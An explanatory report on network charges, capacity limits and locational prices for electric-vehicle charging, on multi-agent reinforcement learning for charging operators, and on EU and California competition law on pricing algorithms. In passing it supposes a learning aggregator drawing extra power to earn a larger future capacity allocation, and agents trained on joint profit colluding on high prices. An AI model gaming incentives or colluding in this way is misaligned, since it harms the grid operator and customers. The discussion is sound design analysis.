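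A weakness of a monthly peak charge is that once a household has reached a high peak, it can repeat that peak for the rest of the month without paying a higher charge. A segmented tariff avoids this by charging for every kilowatt-hour at a rate that rises in steps with the power drawn. In a simulation of ten German networks by Semmelmann and colleagues, moving all households to hourly energy prices raised the cost of reinforcing the grid from €22 million to €55 million under ordinary network charges. Segmented charges kept the increase below €1 million, according to Hirth.

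Panda, Li and Tindemans (2024) studied segmented tariffs at public chargers, using records from over 1,200 Dutch charging points. Charging that followed day-ahead prices raised the average peak there by at most 16%, so the peak to prevent was smaller.

All these charges depend on each customer's own load. Two operators on one transformer could each keep their own peak low but reach it in the same hour, and neither would pay extra for the overlap.

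### Capacity subscriptions and limits

Under a capacity subscription, a customer chooses and pays for a power level in advance, and either pays extra to exceed it or cannot exceed it. Hirth summarises a simulation by Hennig and colleagues of fifty households behind a 120 kW transformer. About eight electric cars were enough to overload the transformer when network charges were fixed or depended only on the energy used, but the overload did not occur with a capacity subscription. Hennig and colleagues also simulated fifty Dutch households with 25 cars. Charging at the lowest price produced the highest spikes, and both subscriptions and contracts that limit a customer's capacity spread the load.

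Subscriptions don't always prevent overloads. Geske and colleagues simulated 166 households in Luxembourg in 2040 with both hourly prices and a capacity subscription. Many had cars, heat pumps, solar panels and batteries. When 60% of the households responded to the price, the transformer was overloaded for 970 hours a year, 664 of them because the households drew too much power and the rest because they exported too much. If the subscribed levels add up to more than the transformer can carry, synchronised software can overload it by using every household's full subscription at once. A DSO can avoid this by selling less capacity, but then it no longer benefits from households peaking at different times, which made the network cheap to build. Hennig and colleagues' 120 kW, divided equally, would give each household only 2.4 kW.

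A limit can also follow the actual load. ElaadNL's *Charge management of electric vehicles at home* (2022) describes a Dutch pilot with 138 households, grouped into four virtual neighbourhoods, in which home energy management systems controlled charging. Dynamic limits reduced the peak load on the low-voltage network by 40%, while static limits moved the same peak to a later time. The limits never reduced a car's charging current below 6 amperes, and ElaadNL expects larger peak reductions with more cars and the freedom to stop charging altogether. Households could override the control system, as in the managed charging that Bailey and colleagues tested.

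When several companies share a transformer, the DSO has to divide its spare capacity between them. The two operators from the earlier example must each deliver 200 kWh, at 10 cents per kWh in the cheap hour or 14 cents in the expensive one, and the transformer has 300 kW to spare. If they can now divide their charging between the hours and the DSO limits each to 150 kW, each delivers 150 kWh in the cheap hour and 50 kWh in the expensive one, for €22. Together they pay €44, less than the €48 they paid when one of them moved all its cars. The transformer is not overloaded, and neither operator has to guess what the other will do.

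The equal division suits operators with equal needs. If one has no cars on a given day, its 150 kW stays unused while the other still pays for 50 kWh at the higher price. The DSO could let them trade their shares, but an operator might refuse to sell to a competitor for the same drivers. Karlsson and Grauers' truck-stop simulation suggests that limits can also weaken price competition if they leave rival sites short of capacity in the rush hour.

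### A three-tier charge in Utrecht

The field experiment in Utrecht combined a network charge with a limit on how much cheap capacity was available. Brinkel and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. The DSO, Stedin, forecasts the load on each transformer without electric cars.
2. From this it calculates how much power the operator can use at each of three rates in every period.
3. It sends these amounts to the operator automatically.
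4. The aggregator plans the charging to minimise the combined cost of energy and the network charge.

The network charge was zero while the total load on the transformer stayed below 60% of its capacity. Each additional kilowatt-hour cost 1.2 cents between 60% and 80%, and 4 cents above 80%. This was meant to avoid a rebound peak, because once the free capacity in a period was used up, charging more cars cost more.

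The project started in January 2021 and covered more than 300 public charging stations on over 150 local networks. The published results cover only five of these networks, from April 2022. The aggregator recalculated its schedules every ten minutes, based on forecasts of when each car would leave and how much energy it needed. It controlled 73% of the charging sessions. The rest belonged to occasional users, whose habits it could not predict.

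The scheme cut the time with an overload by 21%, to 1.3% of the time. Errors in Stedin's forecast alone caused overloads about 0.2% of the time, because the overload limit depended on the forecast. The table shows how much of the charging took place at each rate.

| Network charge per kWh | Uncontrolled | Experiment | Simulation with the charge | Simulation with energy prices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
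| 0 cents | 25.5% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.2 cents | 40.6% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| 4 cents | 34.0% | 28.1% | 22.0% | 23.1% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the network charge accounts for little of the 21%. Based on the shares in the table, the average network charge is 1.37 cents per kWh when the scheduler ignores the charge and 1.32 cents when the scheduler includes it. The incentive was therefore tiny, since the operator saves only about 2 cents on a 40 kWh charge. Wholesale prices in 2022 often varied by far more than 4 cents per kWh within a day, so a low wholesale price could easily outweigh the highest network rate.

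Brinkel and colleagues also find that the rates give the operator little reason to stop before the limit, because once the load is above 80%, another kilowatt-hour costs 4 cents whether the transformer is at 81% or 105%. They recommend a higher rate from about 95%.

The cars also limited the results, because many models go into an idle mode and stop responding if their charging pauses. The aggregator therefore kept the current at 8 amperes or more, and later lowered this minimum to 6. In the simulation, removing the minimum reduced the overloaded time from 0.9% to 0.5%, a much larger improvement than adding the network charge produced, but this change depends on the carmakers.

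The experiment had one operator and no learning rivals. With several operators, the DSO would set a separate amount of cheap capacity for each. This would keep them from crowding into the same free period, but the DSO would have to decide how to divide the capacity among them, as it would with a capacity limit. Regulators might also object to charges that differ from one street to the next. Brinkel and colleagues leave open whether the scheme would satisfy the rule against discrimination between customers.

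### Paying aggregators to spread their load

Samende and colleagues, whose trial data showed a new peak at 1 a.m., propose a "localised demand diversification service" in which the DSO rewards aggregators for avoiding such peaks. The DSO regularly assigns each aggregator a capacity based on its past demand and the current state of the network. Demand below 40% of this capacity counts as low, 40% to 70% as ideal, 70% to 100% as high, and anything above 100% as a critical overload. An aggregator with a capacity of 100 kW should therefore keep its cars' total demand between 40 and 70 kW as much of the time as possible.

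The service pays the aggregator a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour it uses within its capacity. If the aggregator exceeds that capacity, the DSO may withhold part of the money, but can waive this deduction when the network is not congested. The aggregator also receives a reward that grows as it spreads its demand more evenly.

Samende and colleagues conclude that the service can effectively reduce herding, but they give no outcome figures for it and leave its real-time operation to future work. Until someone publishes such figures, the proposal is best judged by its incentives.

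The waiver is sensible, because an aggregator that exceeds its capacity on a quiet night does no harm. The reward for improvement is riskier, because an aggregator that starts with a sharp peak can earn more than one that already spreads its charging well and has little left to improve. Basing the capacity on past demand could also encourage an aggregator to draw more power now to receive a larger capacity later. A program that learns to maximise its payments over several months might learn to do this without anyone intending it. The DSO could reduce both problems by comparing aggregators with a common standard instead of with their own past demand.

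With several aggregators, the service protects the transformer only if their combined capacity is no more than the transformer can spare. Otherwise, the transformer could be overloaded even while every aggregator is in its ideal zone.

### Prices for a single transformer

A locational price adds the cost of local congestion to the wholesale price. This cost is the amount that one more unit of network capacity would save. When the network has spare capacity, this cost is zero and the local price equals the wholesale price.

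In the example, the operators need 400 kWh between them. The cheapest schedule within the transformer's limit costs €44 and uses all 300 kW in the cheap hour, leaving 100 kWh for the expensive one. One more kilowatt of capacity would let one more kilowatt-hour move to the cheap hour, saving 4 cents. The locational price in the cheap hour is therefore 10 + 4 = 14 cents per kWh. The 4 cents is called the dual variable, or shadow price, of the limit. In a larger network, optimal power flow calculates such a price for every connection point and can also include cable and voltage limits.

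At these prices the operators pay €56 for energy that costs €44. The DSO collects the other €12, which is 4 cents for each of the 300 kWh in the cheap hour. Under the equal limits, the operators used the transformer in the same way and kept the €12, so they would probably prefer limits, at least if the DSO doesn't charge for them.

Both hours now cost 14 cents, so the local price gives operators no reason to prefer either one, and they may still crowd into the same hour. An equilibrium wholesale price has the same weakness. Fixing the quantity along with the price, as the Utrecht scheme did by limiting the free capacity, would solve this, as would letting operators bid for capacity before the price is final.

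Local prices worked well in some simulations. Hirth describes one by Li, Wu and Oren, who modelled a Danish-style fleet on a test network with 4,779 customers. With only the system-wide price, the aggregators charged all the cars in the cheapest hour and congested the feeder. Local prices spread the charging over several hours.

Huang and Sandström got a less encouraging result for a Swedish district with 1,321 customers and twelve substations. Charging different prices at different substations lowered the district's peak but not the peaks at individual substations, probably because the cheap hours now varied between substations but cars behind the same substation still shared a price and charged together.

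Prices based on a forecast can increase peak load. In a Swiss simulation of 300 households by Winzer and Hensler-Ludwig, a tariff proportional to the forecast grid load more than doubled the peak in 2050, when 78% of households had an electric car. Lersch and colleagues found that hourly energy prices raised the highest load on a German test network's transformer from 29% to 70% of its rating, and that adding a dynamic network charge raised it to 91%. A network charge that is low when energy is cheap strengthens the incentive to charge cars at those hours. A local price has to react to the charging itself to prevent these peaks.

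The value of a separate local price depends partly on how closely local load follows the wholesale price. The two usually peaked together in Utrecht, but Lundblad concludes that in Sweden conditions in the wholesale price area do not correlate with those on the local grid, so the wholesale price is a poor guide for local charging.

### Competing stations that pay local prices

Surani, Wu and Scaglione (2024), in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Pricing and Scheduling Control*, combined locational prices with competing operators that learn. This puts the study on both sides of the usual divide between research on price competition and research on the grid. (*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Charging Pricing for Autonomous Mobility on Demand System* also gives each charging station its own locational price, in a model where self-driving cars carry passengers and choose where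 to charge.)

In Surani and colleagues' simulation, each station sets the price drivers pay and decides when to charge their cars, learning only from past events. Drivers vary in how long they travel, how long they wait and how flexible they are. A station's profit is what drivers pay minus the cost of electricity at its locational price. Charging many cars on a congested part of the network therefore raises an operator's own costs, which gives it an incentive to avoid congestion even without instructions to protect the grid.

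Competition often led the stations to inefficient policies, because each kept disrupting what the others had learned. Surani and colleagues therefore used a method called minimax to train some agents to prepare for the worst their rivals could do. During training, these agents treat the contest as a constant-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. They earned more than competitors without this training, and their presence made learning more stable.

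A textbook minimax strategy, which minimises an operator's worst-case average cost, can still leave a transformer overloaded. In the original game, each operator had to choose a single hour, and the DSO charged each of them €16 if they chose the same one. An operator that uses each hour half of the time pays €32 on average, whatever its rival does, and no other strategy guarantees a lower cost. But if both operators play this way, they use the same hour on half of all days, and each pays €8 more on average than if they took turns. This game is much simpler than Surani and colleagues' setting, but it shows that stable learning and higher profits are not enough to judge whether the grid is better off.

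Local prices also make collusion harder to recognise. When a cable is congested, two stations behind it face higher costs at the same time and may both raise their prices without coordinating. An authority that compared their prices with the wholesale price would mistake the congestion charge for a markup.

### A grid operator that learns

The DSO might itself use learning software to set its prices. Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026) studied a related case in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*. Their grid operator runs a whole power system, so it resembles a national system operator more than a DSO. It plans power stations' output for the next day and can set the prices at which other participants buy and sell. These participants own batteries and, in some experiments, solar panels and appliances. Like charging operators, they can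 shift their demand to cheaper hours.

The grid operator's reward falls with the cost of power and with the square of any gap between planned generation and demand. If demand exceeds the plan, the operator has to use reserves, which are expensive and polluting power stations that can start at short notice. Levy and colleagues first trained the operator to plan generation without batteries in the system. It used more reserves than a simple rule that planned for the average forecast, because demand varied randomly around its average by only about a tenth of a per cent, which left the learner almost nothing to improve.

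They then added batteries and compared two kinds of price. With a linear price, total demand fell but reserve use rose. With a quadratic price, which rises more steeply the more a participant buys at once, reserve use fell substantially but total demand rose because of battery activity. The trade-off remained when the battery owners also learned, and demand rose slightly further.

A DSO could use a quadratic price to discourage each charging operator from charging all its cars at once. But the price in this model depends on each participant's own purchases, so several operators could still make moderate purchases in the same hour and together overload a transformer. The price would have to rise with their combined load to prevent that.

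Learning on both sides also adds to non-stationarity, because operators adapt to prices that the DSO is still changing in response to them. Levy and colleagues trained the two sides in alternation and do not claim that the result is a Nash equilibrium. They warn that even modest forecasting errors led to shortfalls or excess generation. Each training phase covered 192,000 simulated half-hours, or about eleven years, so a DSO that learned directly on a real network would be testing prices on paying customers for that long.

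## Training operators' agents to cooperate

Agents that disrupt each other's learning on a live network could train together in a simulator, with access to each other's data, and then operate separately. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Several research groups have applied it to charging, usually with chargers that belong to one company or pursue a common goal. The researchers measure bills, profits or the smoothness of the load, but don't examine whether competing companies would take part.

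### Training together, acting alone

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to work from the 1950s on team decisions, in which a planner solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member its part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it the dominant approach for cooperating agents. One common version gives extra information to the critic, the network that predicts future reward:

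1. In a simulator, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, as it will have to do later.
2. A shared memory records what all the agents observed, did and earned.
3. The critic learns to predict reward from everyone's observations and actions.
4. Each agent changes its policy in the direction that the critic predicts will earn more.
5. After training, the programmer discards the critic and installs each policy at its own site, where it uses only local observations.

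The example of two operators choosing between two hours shows why this helps. While B is still learning, A's average cost for the cheap hour keeps moving between €20 and €36, so A's estimate is always out of date. A critic that also receives B's choice as input can store two figures, €20 if A uses the hour alone and €36 if B uses it too, and both stay correct however B's behaviour changes.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built a widely used design on this principle, called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent has its own critic, which predicts only that agent's reward, so the agents may have conflicting aims. In training, the critic of agent *i* moves its prediction towards the target

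*yᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *γQᵢ*(*o′*, *a₁′*, *a₂′*, …)

where *rᵢ* is the agent's latest reward, *o′* stands for all agents' next observations, and *a₁′*, *a₂′* and so on are the actions their policies would then choose. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The *Qᵢ* on the right is an older copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the target from shifting too fast.

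QMIX gives the whole team a single reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it divides the team's value among the agents. Each agent scores its own possible actions, and a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate *Q_tot* of the team's future reward. The target is

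*y* = *r* + *γ* max *Q_tot*(next situation, joint action)

where *r* is the team's reward and the maximum is over all combinations of actions. The mixing network may never lower *Q_tot* when one agent's score rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-scoring action, and together they get the combination that *Q_tot* ranks highest, without having to search through all of them.

| | MADDPG | QMIX |
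|---|---|---|
| Reward | one per agent | one for the team |
| Data needed from each agent in training | observations, actions and policy | scores of its actions, and its share of the overall state and reward |
| Kept after training | each agent's policy | each agent's own scores |

QMIX can let agents share less information because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, its mixing network could receive only the agents' scores and send back corrections. But somebody still has to know the state of the whole system and add up the team's reward, which for operators means knowing everyone's profits.

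The rule that makes QMIX efficient also limits it when operators share a transformer. Rashid and colleagues explain that the method cannot represent a situation in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The two operators are in this situation. With the €16 charge, they pay a total of €48 if they use different hours, €72 if both choose the cheap hour and €88 if both choose the expensive one. The cheap hour is A's best choice only when B chooses the expensive one, but QMIX has to rank A's hours in the same order whatever B does.

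If all four combinations are equally common in the training data, QMIX's closest possible fit estimates the cost at €56 both when the operators split and when both take the cheap hour. Each agent then scores the cheap hour higher, so both choose it and overload the transformer. With other training data, QMIX can learn one of the two splits, but only by overestimating the cost of the other. A later extension, MAVEN, gives all agents a common random signal at the start of each episode, much like the operators' morning coin toss, so it needs communication at that point.

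### Twenty households and one price

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Talata and Hashemi, 2024) compares central and independent training for up to 20 home chargers on one transformer. It is a grid study with no competing operators. Each charger's agent receives the current electricity price, the energy its car still needs and the car's departure time. Each agent has its own reward, which falls as its charging bill rises and with any shortfall in the battery's charge. The price rises with the square of the chargers' total load, but the model has no hard transformer limit.

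Both versions use the same basic algorithm, but the critic receives every agent's data in central training and only its own agent's data in independent training. After 10,000 training episodes, both versions charged the cars successfully. With ten chargers, central training made the average charging rate at least 36% smoother, measured by adding up its changes from one time step to the next. Across the tests, charging costs were about 9.1% lower with central training. Under independent training, the gap between the worst-off and best-off agents widened as the number of chargers grew.

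A smooth load can still be high. Twenty cars all charging steadily at full power would score almost perfectly on smoothness while putting the greatest possible load on the transformer. The lower bills are better evidence that the cars spread out their charging, because the price rises when many charge at once. Some of the gain may also come from the two versions' different learning rates and slightly different networks.

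Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues also proved that once the critics have learned accurately, both kinds of training change the policies in the same direction on average, with more random variation under central training. Any lasting advantage must therefore arise earlier, while the critics are still learning and the other agents keep changing. The proof also shows that an agent trained with shared data still minimises its own bill. It adjusts to the others only because crowding raises the price it pays.

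### Stations with one owner or one reward

Most other charging studies make the agents cooperate by giving them a common interest. An early example is *Intelligent Electric Vehicle Charging Recommendation Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Its simulated stations in Beijing and Shanghai bid for drivers, but they all share one reward, which increases when drivers wait less and pay less.

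In *Profit Maximization for Electric Vehicle Charging Stations Using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Chiu and Tsai (2025) assume that one operator owns all the stations, and they reward every agent with the total profit. The agents control three stations, each with a 200 kWh battery and its own renewable power, and decide every hour how much energy to put into the cars and the batteries. A coordinator announces total demand and arranges trades between the stations. Drivers pay 1.2 times the wholesale price, so the agents do not set prices or compete on them. The study leaves network limits to the distribution system operator and does not examine effects on the grid.

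This version of QMIX has two mixing networks and uses the lower of their two estimates, because this kind of algorithm tends to overestimate the value of actions that did well by chance. The table gives the average monthly profit in dollars over the last ten months of training, with price data from the eastern and western United States.

| Method | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX with two mixing networks | 33,063 | 27,377 |
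| Ordinary QMIX | 31,392 | 24,298 |
| Single-agent DQN | 25,788 | 14,707 |
| MAPPO (PPO with a central critic) | 5,980 | 5,718 |
| MADDPG | −17,582 | −1,227 |
| Independent actor-critic | −174,814 | −181,534 |
| Upper bound with perfect foresight | 35,931 | 29,348 |

The new method earned 5.3% and 12.7% more than ordinary QMIX and came within about 8% of the upper bound. But central training alone wasn't enough, since MADDPG and MAPPO also train with shared information and both did far worse than the single-agent method. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error, so the very large losses at the bottom of the table may be due more to those settings than to independent learning.

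Central training is easiest at a single charging station, since one company already has all the data. *Agent-Based Decentralized Energy Management of EV Charging Station with Solar Photovoltaics* (Fan, Huang and Wang, 2024) simulates a station with 20 chargers, two of them unreliable, and makes each charger an agent. The agents lose reward if the station exceeds the capacity of its grid connection. The main method is MADDPG with a network that retains information about earlier prices and solar output.

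| Method | Monthly energy cost | Unfinished charging |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised DQN | 1,361.6 | 82.1 |
| MADDPG | 1,102.3 | 584.5 |
| MADDPG with memory | 1,086.2 | 349.6 |
| The same, with frequent rewards | 1,021.6 | 28.9 |

Changing the reward improved service the most. In the last version, an agent loses reward not only when its car leaves without enough energy, but as soon as the car is running out of time and charging too slowly. This change alone cut unfinished charging by 92%.

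Fan and colleagues simulated faults by replacing the data from the unreliable chargers with random values. The centralised method then controlled the healthy chargers erratically, while the separately acting agents carried on as before. This is a practical advantage, but an unsurprising one, since after training no charger uses another's data. A faulty charger is also a poor model of a competitor, which would take the cheap power or the customers rather than send random data.

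The fourth study extends cooperation to prices. Bu, Li and Li (2024), in *Decentralized Collaborative Pricing and Shunting for Multiple EV Charging Stations*, simulated two stations whose chargers learn from the stations' combined reward. They don't say who owns the stations. The agents lose reward for exceeding their station's power limit, but the simulation doesn't include a shared network. A "data operator" compares the number of cars at each station and orders the emptier one to cut its price for the next arrival. The station then recovers the discount from the same driver later in the stay.

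With 25 arriving cars, the usual split between the two stations changed from 1 and 24 to 12 and 13. The researchers tested the price rule with QMIX and with VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' scores instead of mixing them. The table shows the average reward, where less negative is better.

| Cars | VDN, fixed tariff | VDN, price rule | QMIX, fixed tariff | QMIX, price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
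| 6 | −299 | −141 | −218 | −401 |
| 12 | −201 | −63 | −314 | −113 |
| 25 | −547 | −442 | −1,732 | −696 |

The price rule raised the reward in five of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other, which used QMIX and six cars. Both sides of each comparison used central training, so the results measure the effect of the price rule but not whether training together helped. Bu and colleagues call the price cuts "competition", although a shared intermediary orders them.

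None of the four studies tested its trained agents alongside unfamiliar rivals, such as agents that another company had trained with a different method for its own profit.

### Why a competitor would refuse

With a team reward, an operator's agent may give up some of its own profit if that raises a rival's profit by more. In the two-hour example, it would pay €28 for the expensive hour so that its rival could pay €20 for the other. The operators could take turns and pay €24 each on average, but an operator that always needed the expensive hour would want compensation.

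An operator could also agree to joint training and later change its software. The change saves it money only if the charge for overloads is low enough. With no charge, an operator that stops taking turns and always uses the cheap hour cuts its average bill from €24 to €20. With a €16 charge, the same change raises its bill to €28, because its rival also uses the cheap hour every other day and together they cause an overload. Joint training can therefore help operators find a good equilibrium, but it can't keep them in an arrangement that one of them would gain by leaving.

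A harder obstacle is that MADDPG's critic needs the rivals' observations, actions and policies. Lowe and colleagues show that an agent can instead estimate the policies from records of what each rival observed and did, but a charging operator sees little of this beyond its rivals' posted prices.

Each company could instead train its agent alone in a simulator with invented rivals. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents can become too specialised in beating the competitors they trained with and then fail when those competitors change. To prevent this, they train several policies for each agent and pick one at random in every episode, so that no agent learns against a single fixed opponent. An operator could do this without anyone else's data, but its results would depend on how closely the invented rivals resembled the real ones. If the match is poor, the agent may respond badly to real competitors,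 like the Q-learner that kept its price near the monopoly level while a newcomer undercut it.

If the agents also set prices, a team reward gives them the same objective as a monopolist. The two roadside sites with fifteen customers earn the most together, €360 an hour, when both charge the maximum of 80 cents. Agents trained on joint profit would learn to do this, and the collusion would not be tacit, because their designers chose that objective.

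### What competition law allows

Knowing a rival's load can help an operator avoid drawing power in the same hour, but it can also help the two keep prices high. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that to coordinate, firms need a common understanding, a way to detect departures from it, and a credible punishment. Load data helps firms detect departures. Suppose the two roadside sites both charge 80 cents and share the fifteen cars, so that each sells about 300 kWh an hour. If one site suddenly draws 400 kWh in an hour, its rival can infer that it has filled its chargers, perhaps by offering a discount that isn't on its public price list.

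Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a European Union note to the OECD, summarises the case law and the 2023 guidelines. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. Exchanging sensitive information such as prices, costs, capacity or production can be enough, even through a third party or a common algorithm. If a firm receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market, the law presumes that it uses them, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it.

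Joint training between rivals would therefore be risky even if its only purpose were to protect a transformer. But the OECD recognises that sharing can benefit a whole system when firms depend on each other, citing financial stability as an example. Operators could make a similar case for a shared cable, but would find it hard to justify sharing prices.

European law is more lenient when competitors have no contact with each other. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, and parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Programs that separately learned to charge high prices from posted prices and their own sales would probably escape the prohibition, since separate learning is another plausible explanation. But a company can't avoid liability for an illegal arrangement by blaming its algorithm,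 because the law treats the software as under the company's control, like an employee.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against collusion, and California's Cartwright Act also prohibit agreements in restraint of trade, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Neither law covers companies whose programs arrive at high prices independently, without an agreement.

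Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* has made it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price or commercial term it recommends. Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability* defines such an algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. An operator's private program isn't common because it has only one user. Software from a shared supplier could be a common pricing algorithm if it uses competitors' data.

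An early version of California's law would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped the ban. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that the new offences may cover little that was not already illegal, because they still require a conspiracy or coercion.

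The larger change may be the lower standard for starting a case. A plaintiff in California now only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. In federal cases under the Sherman Act, the complaint must also tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, which is hard when each company can say that its software learned its prices on its own. A plaintiff in California still has to prove the agreement.

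### Sharing less

The DSO could publish only the transformer's spare capacity. A forecast of the capacity left after household demand would reveal nothing about any operator, but it would also do little to stop operators from charging in the same hour. In the two-hour example, both operators would learn that 300 kW is available in the cheap hour, and each might still try to use all of it.

Figures that include the chargers' load would be more useful for learning, but they would also reveal more about rivals. If the DSO reports that 100 of the 300 kW remained unused, an operator that drew 60 kW can work out that its only rival drew 140 kW. With ten operators, the same subtraction gives only the combined draw of the other nine, though the OECD warns that even combined data can be risky if it allows precise conclusions about rivals.

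Publishing the figures a day later would reduce the danger, because agents would discover rivals' price cuts more slowly, making punishment less of a threat. Under the EU guidelines, information can count as historical once it is several times older than the usual pricing cycle. Yesterday's load might qualify for operators that change prices every hour, although the European Union stresses that this depends on the market. Day-old data could still help agents learn which hours are crowded.

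A neutral scheduler could keep the operators' data entirely separate. Each operator would send the scheduler only the amount of energy its cars need and the deadline, and would receive only its own power limit in return. The scheduler would not handle prices. The DSO or an independent body could run it, and it would not need a learning algorithm, since dividing known capacity among known requests is an ordinary calculation.

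Operators would have an incentive to exaggerate their requests. If the scheduler divides the 300 kW in proportion to the requests and both operators truthfully ask for 200 kWh, each gets 150 kW and pays €22 for its energy. If A asks for 400 kWh instead, it gets 200 kW and pays €20, while B gets 100 kW and pays €24. A fee of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour of capacity in the cheap hour would remove A's gain, because power would then cost the same in both hours.

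Even this scheduler could raise legal problems. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers commercial terms such as availability and output, so it could include a system that uses rivals' data to decide how much power each may sell, even if the system never sets a price. Using the system would be unlawful only if it involved coercion or an agreement that restrains trade. The legal risk would be lower if the scheduler limited charging only when the transformer was close to its rating and never passed one company's requests to another.
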